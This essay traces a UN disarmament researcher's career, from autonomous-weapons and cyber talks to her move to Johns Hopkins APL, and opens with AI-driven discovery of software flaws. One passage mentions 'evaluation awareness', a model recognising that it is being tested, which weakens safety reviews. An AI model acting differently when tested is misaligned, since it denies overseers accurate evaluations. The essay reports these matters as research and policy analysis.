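Automated discovery of software flaws has advanced the most since Vignard wrote the paper. Her main example was a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which machines had to find and repair flaws within seconds instead of the usual months. DARPA finished a successor contest in August 2025. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. A repair took 45 minutes on average.

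By April 2026, AI could do this better than all but the most skilled people. The AI company Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could secure their own software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report from May, states that the company and about fifty partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. These results strongly support Vignard's view that no complex software is completely secure. The limited release also fits her point about the private sector, since a company decided who could use the model first.

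Repairs have not kept up with findings. By early November, the project's public tally listed 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The gap is smaller than these figures suggest because, as Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing*, outsiders can only measure findings in open-source software. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products without reporting it in the tally. But Anthropic also named people's limited capacity to check and repair flaws as the bottleneck. Open-source developers needed two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw.

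Machines now find flaws at the speed Vignard anticipated, while repairs still depend largely on people. This makes her question about weapons out of contact more pressing than it was in 2017. If their owners cannot update them, a newly discovered flaw stays open for as long as the weapons are deployed. Anthropic, however, expects developers to catch many more flaws before releasing their software. Vignard gave little attention to the possibility that automation might eventually favour the defender.

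Later events support her concern about malicious actors. Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, described in *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* how he used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in an add-on that more than 40,000 websites use. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, wrote that Google had reported an AI framework turning security updates into working attacks without human involvement. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), who is sceptical about Anthropic's project, denied in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, the ability to find them is even more widespread.

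Vignard also warned against treating AI's success in games as evidence about war, citing AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and a program that played the video game Dota. She wrote that games are limited environments and that programmers set many of the boundaries. This was too cautious about what AI would be able to do, at least for software. The contests of 2016 and 2025 were also artificial, and within months of the second one AI was finding thousands of flaws in programs that people use every day.

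Her warning holds up much better for reliability in battle. In software, people can check a reported flaw before they act on it, and they often need to. Poireault reported that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 reports from Anthropic's project and found that 19 described no security flaw. By Anthropic's own figures, about 91 per cent of 1,752 checked findings were valid. A false report takes up some of a developer's time. When a weapon misidentifies a target, there may be no chance to check, and the enemy will be trying to cause the mistake.

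Vignard wrote of neural networks that "we simply do not have the tools" to understand how an AI system reaches its answers. That claim is now out of date. Anthropic has developed methods that describe some of a model's inner workings in plain language, and in one study it trained its model Claude to translate its internal numbers into readable text. These tools work on language models whose developers have full access to them. A government that buys a weapon with commercial components may not have that access.

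The other claim was that nobody could test whether such a system "will perform as requested". This was too strong even in 2017, since testers could measure how often a system made mistakes under known conditions. They could not guarantee its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, and they still can't. Researchers have also become more modest about what studying a model's inner workings can achieve. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda explained why his team had turned to goals it can test on today's models. One of the cases that influenced him was Anthropic's work on "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A weapon review would be much less useful if the system could recognise that it was being tested.

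## UN cyber talks and the move to Johns Hopkins, 2018 to 2026

In her 2017 paper, Vignard advised states to keep their talks on cyber security separate from their talks on autonomous weapons. She worked on both. In 2018 she wrote about the weapons talks under her own name, and by 2020 the cyber talks had become her main job.

### UNIDIR as consultant to the cyber talks

The UN's expert groups on cyber security used UNIDIR as a consultant. The experts usually have other duties at home, and the chair has few staff. A consultant typically prepares background papers, follows the closed sessions and helps the chair turn the discussion into draft text. The consultant has no say in the decision, and all the experts must agree to every sentence. A skilful draft can still help by giving them something specific to amend.

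Vignard led this support. Her biography in UNIDIR's *Cyber Stability Conference* (2020), the programme of an event the institute held that September, credits her with leading the teams that supported four earlier cyber groups. By then she was supporting the chairs of two new bodies. Two of the five earlier groups had ended without a report, including at least one of the four her teams supported. Because the groups met in private, it is impossible to tell which wording came from her.

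The biography calls the cyber work a "special assignment" and says she was "Deputy to the Director" before it. She had therefore left the deputy's job by September 2020, although The Org lists her in it until July 2021. The later date is probably when she left the institute. If so, she was no longer deputy when Robin Geiss became director in 2021.

After the talks failed in 2017, Russia and the United States made rival proposals for continuing them, and in December 2018 the General Assembly adopted both. The Russian proposal created an open-ended working group (OEWG), which any member state could join. The American one created another GGE, with experts from 25 states. The two bodies covered much the same ground and could easily have contradicted each other. One UNIDIR team supported both chairs, which presumably reduced that risk.

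Both bodies reached agreement, the OEWG in March 2021 and the GGE in May. The OEWG's report was important mainly because states that had never had a seat in an expert group now endorsed the norms that earlier groups had worked out. The chair put proposals that lacked general support into a separate summary. The GGE went further on the law, noting that the law of armed conflict applies only in armed conflict and calling for more study of how and when its principles apply to cyber operations. This was progress on the question that had blocked the first group in 2005, but neither report is legally binding.

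At the September 2020 conference, Vignard sat on a panel with officials from Switzerland, Egypt and China and a researcher from the EU Institute for Security Studies. The organisers asked the panel whether a more formal UN dialogue on cyber security should prepare for an agreement or simply give states a lasting place to exchange views. No published record of her answer has been found. In July 2025 states agreed to create a permanent UN forum, without settling whether a binding agreement would follow.

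### Scientists and the weapons talks

Vignard's fullest signed argument from these years is *Manifestos and open letters* (2018), an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that urged scientists to join the CCW talks on autonomous weapons. According to a note under the essay, the views are her own and not UNIDIR's.

She was responding to an August 2017 open letter in which AI and robotics researchers and company founders asked the CCW's member states to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons. Vignard took the letter seriously but thought letters were not enough. She compared it to the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, in which eleven prominent intellectuals, most of them scientists, warned of the dangers of nuclear weapons. The manifesto attracted great attention and led to the Pugwash Conferences, which bring scientists together with people experienced in government and military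 affairs. But she wrote that many would argue its effect on nuclear disarmament was limited.

Vignard wanted scientists at the talks mainly because they know best which problems remain unsolved. It may be impossible to explain how a system reached its output, and its training data may be biased. It may fail in surroundings its designers did not anticipate, or an adversary may feed it misleading data. These problems also affect medicine and driverless cars, but Vignard considered them especially serious in weapons. Only a few national delegations included people with the technical background to explain these problems.

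She was also concerned that governments may dismiss scientists' warnings as advocacy if they are issued from afar. Legal scholars, she pointed out, had gone beyond expressing concern and identified particular questions that autonomy raises for the law of armed conflict and human rights law. She wanted scientists to make similarly specific contributions. The CCW made this fairly easy because it is unusually open to observers, who can often address meetings and organise side events, but few scientists came unless the organisers had invited them to speak. Governments could also include scientists in their delegations.

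The essay draws too sharp a line between open letters and participation. The Pugwash Conferences grew out of the manifesto, so a public appeal can lead to the kind of engagement Vignard wanted. Scientists who participate can also be suspected of advocacy. Those she praised for using their access as observers worked with two groups that campaign for limits on these weapons, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

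Better technical advice could improve the content of an agreement, but it is less clear that it would help states reach one. The CCW talks stalled in 2026 because states disagreed about whether to negotiate at all, not about how the technology works.

That year, Vignard also told the Maxwell School that terms such as "killer robots" and "fully autonomous weapon systems" were not particularly helpful. She explained that autonomy can apply to nearly any function of a system, and that the question to ask was "which of these functions should remain under human control?" This is the central idea of UNIDIR's 2014 framing paper, which names no drafter. The interview shows that she agreed with the paper's approach, but it does not establish whether she wrote it.

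### What Vignard expected from states in 2021

In March 2021, Vignard told an online panel at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that the prospects for binding rules from the UN were "slim", as they were for arms control in general (transcript, *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures*, CNAS, 2021). She attributed this to the state of relations between governments and to the pandemic, a factor she thought people underrated.

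States had planned 25 days of talks on autonomous weapons for 2020 and 2021. By the time of the panel they had held five, in a partly online session that some governments refused to attend. The cyber talks had gone better, with regular informal meetings online, but some states insisted on meeting in person for formal decisions. Vignard was in New York for the OEWG's final session, which began the following week.

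That session ended in agreement, although the pandemic continued and the same governments were at odds. Her forecast concerned binding rules, so the agreement doesn't contradict it, but it suggests that the pandemic was the less important of her two reasons. The weapons talks suggest the same, because after they resumed in person, the CCW's members still made no commitment to binding rules in November 2026.

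Vignard thought the delays might encourage like-minded states to negotiate a ban outside the UN. She neither endorsed nor rejected this, but she worried that the countries most advanced in AI would stay out, and asked what would then restrain them. Løvold later called for action outside the CCW, but the same problem remained, since Russia and the United States had been the main opponents of binding rules within the CCW.

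The panel mainly discussed confidence-building measures, which make conflict through accident or misunderstanding less likely without necessarily limiting what weapons a state may own. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted that formal arms control could work for a technology as general as AI, and likened the idea to trying to control electricity. He thought transparency and common rules of behaviour could still reduce the risks.

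Vignard distinguished between transparency, cooperation and stability measures. Her example of transparency was the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. The United States had attracted a lot of criticism by being the first to publish such a policy, and UNIDIR had found a loophole in the directive's definition in 2017. But other governments could at least read the policy and learn something useful from it.

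She suggested that countries cooperate on common standards for testing weapons and checking that they work as intended. She wanted the United States to develop these standards with its allies and then with other countries, and stressed that the second step was also necessary.

Vignard gave "automated tripwires" as an example of a practical way to limit risk. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had proposed these safeguards in its final report, published that week, to keep machines from escalating a conflict without human intervention. Vignard thought some systems at sea would be good candidates for them in the near future. Tripwires could help against the "flash conflict" she had described in her 2017 paper. But they are software, and she had written in the same paper that states were unlikely to let others inspect their code, so each side would have to trust that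 the other had installed the tripwires and left them switched on.

The commission also wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Vignard agreed completely. The statement would only confirm existing American policy, so the United States would give up little by making it and could use it to press others to follow. Part of this happened in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As with the tripwires, neither country can easily check that the other is keeping its word.

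### The Applied Physics Laboratory

Vignard left UNIDIR in the summer of 2021. According to The Org, she started that October as a senior analyst at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), where she works on international norms for the ethical, legal and social aspects of new military technology. The Org also lists her as a research scholar in science diplomacy and technology policy at the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy, and as a non-resident senior fellow at UNIDIR.

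The list of contributors in Schraagen's *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024) confirms Vignard's two Johns Hopkins affiliations, with APL's National Security Analysis Department and the Institute for Assured Autonomy, but not her job titles. Her name does not appear among the fellows and senior fellows in UNIDIR's *Global Knowledge Network*, so her UNIDIR fellowship has probably ended. It is unclear whether she still holds the Johns Hopkins posts.

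The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) is the largest of the University Affiliated Research Centers, university laboratories with long-term arrangements to do research for the US Department of Defense. AGA's *Jessica Stewart*, an event biography of the head of APL's national security analysis work, describes the laboratory as a "trusted agent" for the department, the intelligence agencies and NASA. Vignard works on the analysis side of the laboratory, which is meant to help senior leaders make decisions. Other staff build things, and APL's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes teams that invent systems, quickly build prototypes and pass them on for development at scale.

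The Institute for Assured Autonomy, run by APL and the university's Whiting School of Engineering, is closer to the questions Vignard had raised at UNIDIR. *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy* (LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues, 2021) describes its purpose as working towards autonomous systems that are safe, secure and reliable and that operate as designed. In 2017 Vignard had doubted that anyone could test a learning system well enough to know whether it had these qualities, and in 2021 she had proposed that states cooperate on testing standards.

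Her only traceable signed publication since the move is "Promoting Responsible State Behavior on the Use of AI in the Military Domain", a chapter in Schraagen's book. According to its subtitle, the chapter offers lessons from multilateral security negotiations on digital technologies, the field she worked in during her last years at UNIDIR. In the UN cyber talks, "responsible state behaviour" is also the standard phrase for the norms that states have accepted without a treaty.

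The book grew out of a workshop in Amsterdam in autumn 2022 with thirty academics and twenty-five people from government, industry and research institutes. The Dutch Ministry of Defence commissioned it to prepare for an international summit on military AI in February 2023.

The book covers much more than weapons. In his introduction, the Dutch cognitive psychologist Jan Maarten Schraagen lists intelligence analysis, logistics, maintenance and personnel training among the military uses of AI. The CCW deals only with weapons, so even a successful treaty there might not cover many of these uses. For example, a program that recommends targets to an officer might fall outside a definition of autonomous weapons but still strongly influence whom the officer attacks.

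### Independence and access

Vignard left an institute whose task, according to the Geneva Internet Platform, is to assist the international community. She joined a laboratory that serves the US government. The United States is a leading military power in AI and helped keep binding rules out of the CCW's 2026 decision.

Critics have raised the problem of military funding for ethics research in a related case. The New Republic reported on ASIMOV, DARPA's programme on the ethics of military AI. The agency requested $5 million for it in 2024, with $22 million to follow in 2025. Some awards went to the arms manufacturers RTX and Lockheed Martin. A philosopher whose team had applied unsuccessfully found it absurd, like "an Onion headline", for a company that would make AI weapons to work out their ethics.

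The criticism applies only partly to APL. The laboratory belongs to a university and does not depend on selling weapons in quantity, so it has less to gain from a lenient standard than a manufacturer does. But the Pentagon is a major customer, which gives APL a reason to avoid conclusions the Pentagon would dislike. APL also works for intelligence agencies, so outsiders presumably cannot read all of its analysis.

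UNIDIR also faced funding pressures, yet it had criticised the definition used by the Netherlands, one of its donors. Funding therefore doesn't determine what a researcher will conclude. UNIDIR did have the advantage of several donors, and it published its papers, so others could check them for bias.

The case for the move is that engineers and diplomats can learn from each other. According to *Toward a Balanced Approach*, a chapter on bridging the military, policy and technical communities, the Pentagon based its five ethical principles for AI on dialogue between policymakers, technologists and the people who operate the systems. In 2021, Vignard had praised the publication of these principles. Her 2018 essay had asked scientists to come to the diplomats, and working at APL allowed her to share a diplomat's experience with them. Someone who has watched governments reject draft after draft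 can tell engineers, while they can still change a design, which safeguards other countries might accept.

Her public statements do not show whether the new employer changed her views. At the CNAS panel she had already spoken from an American point of view, of pressing "our friends and allies" to adopt norms, but she was answering a question about American policy, and elsewhere in the discussion she described how the commission's report looked from abroad. She has signed only one chapter in the years since, which is too little for a comparison. Whether or not her views changed, other governments may be more suspicious of a proposal from APL than of the same proposal from UNIDIR, which would make it harder for her to use her experience at the UN, where she gained it.
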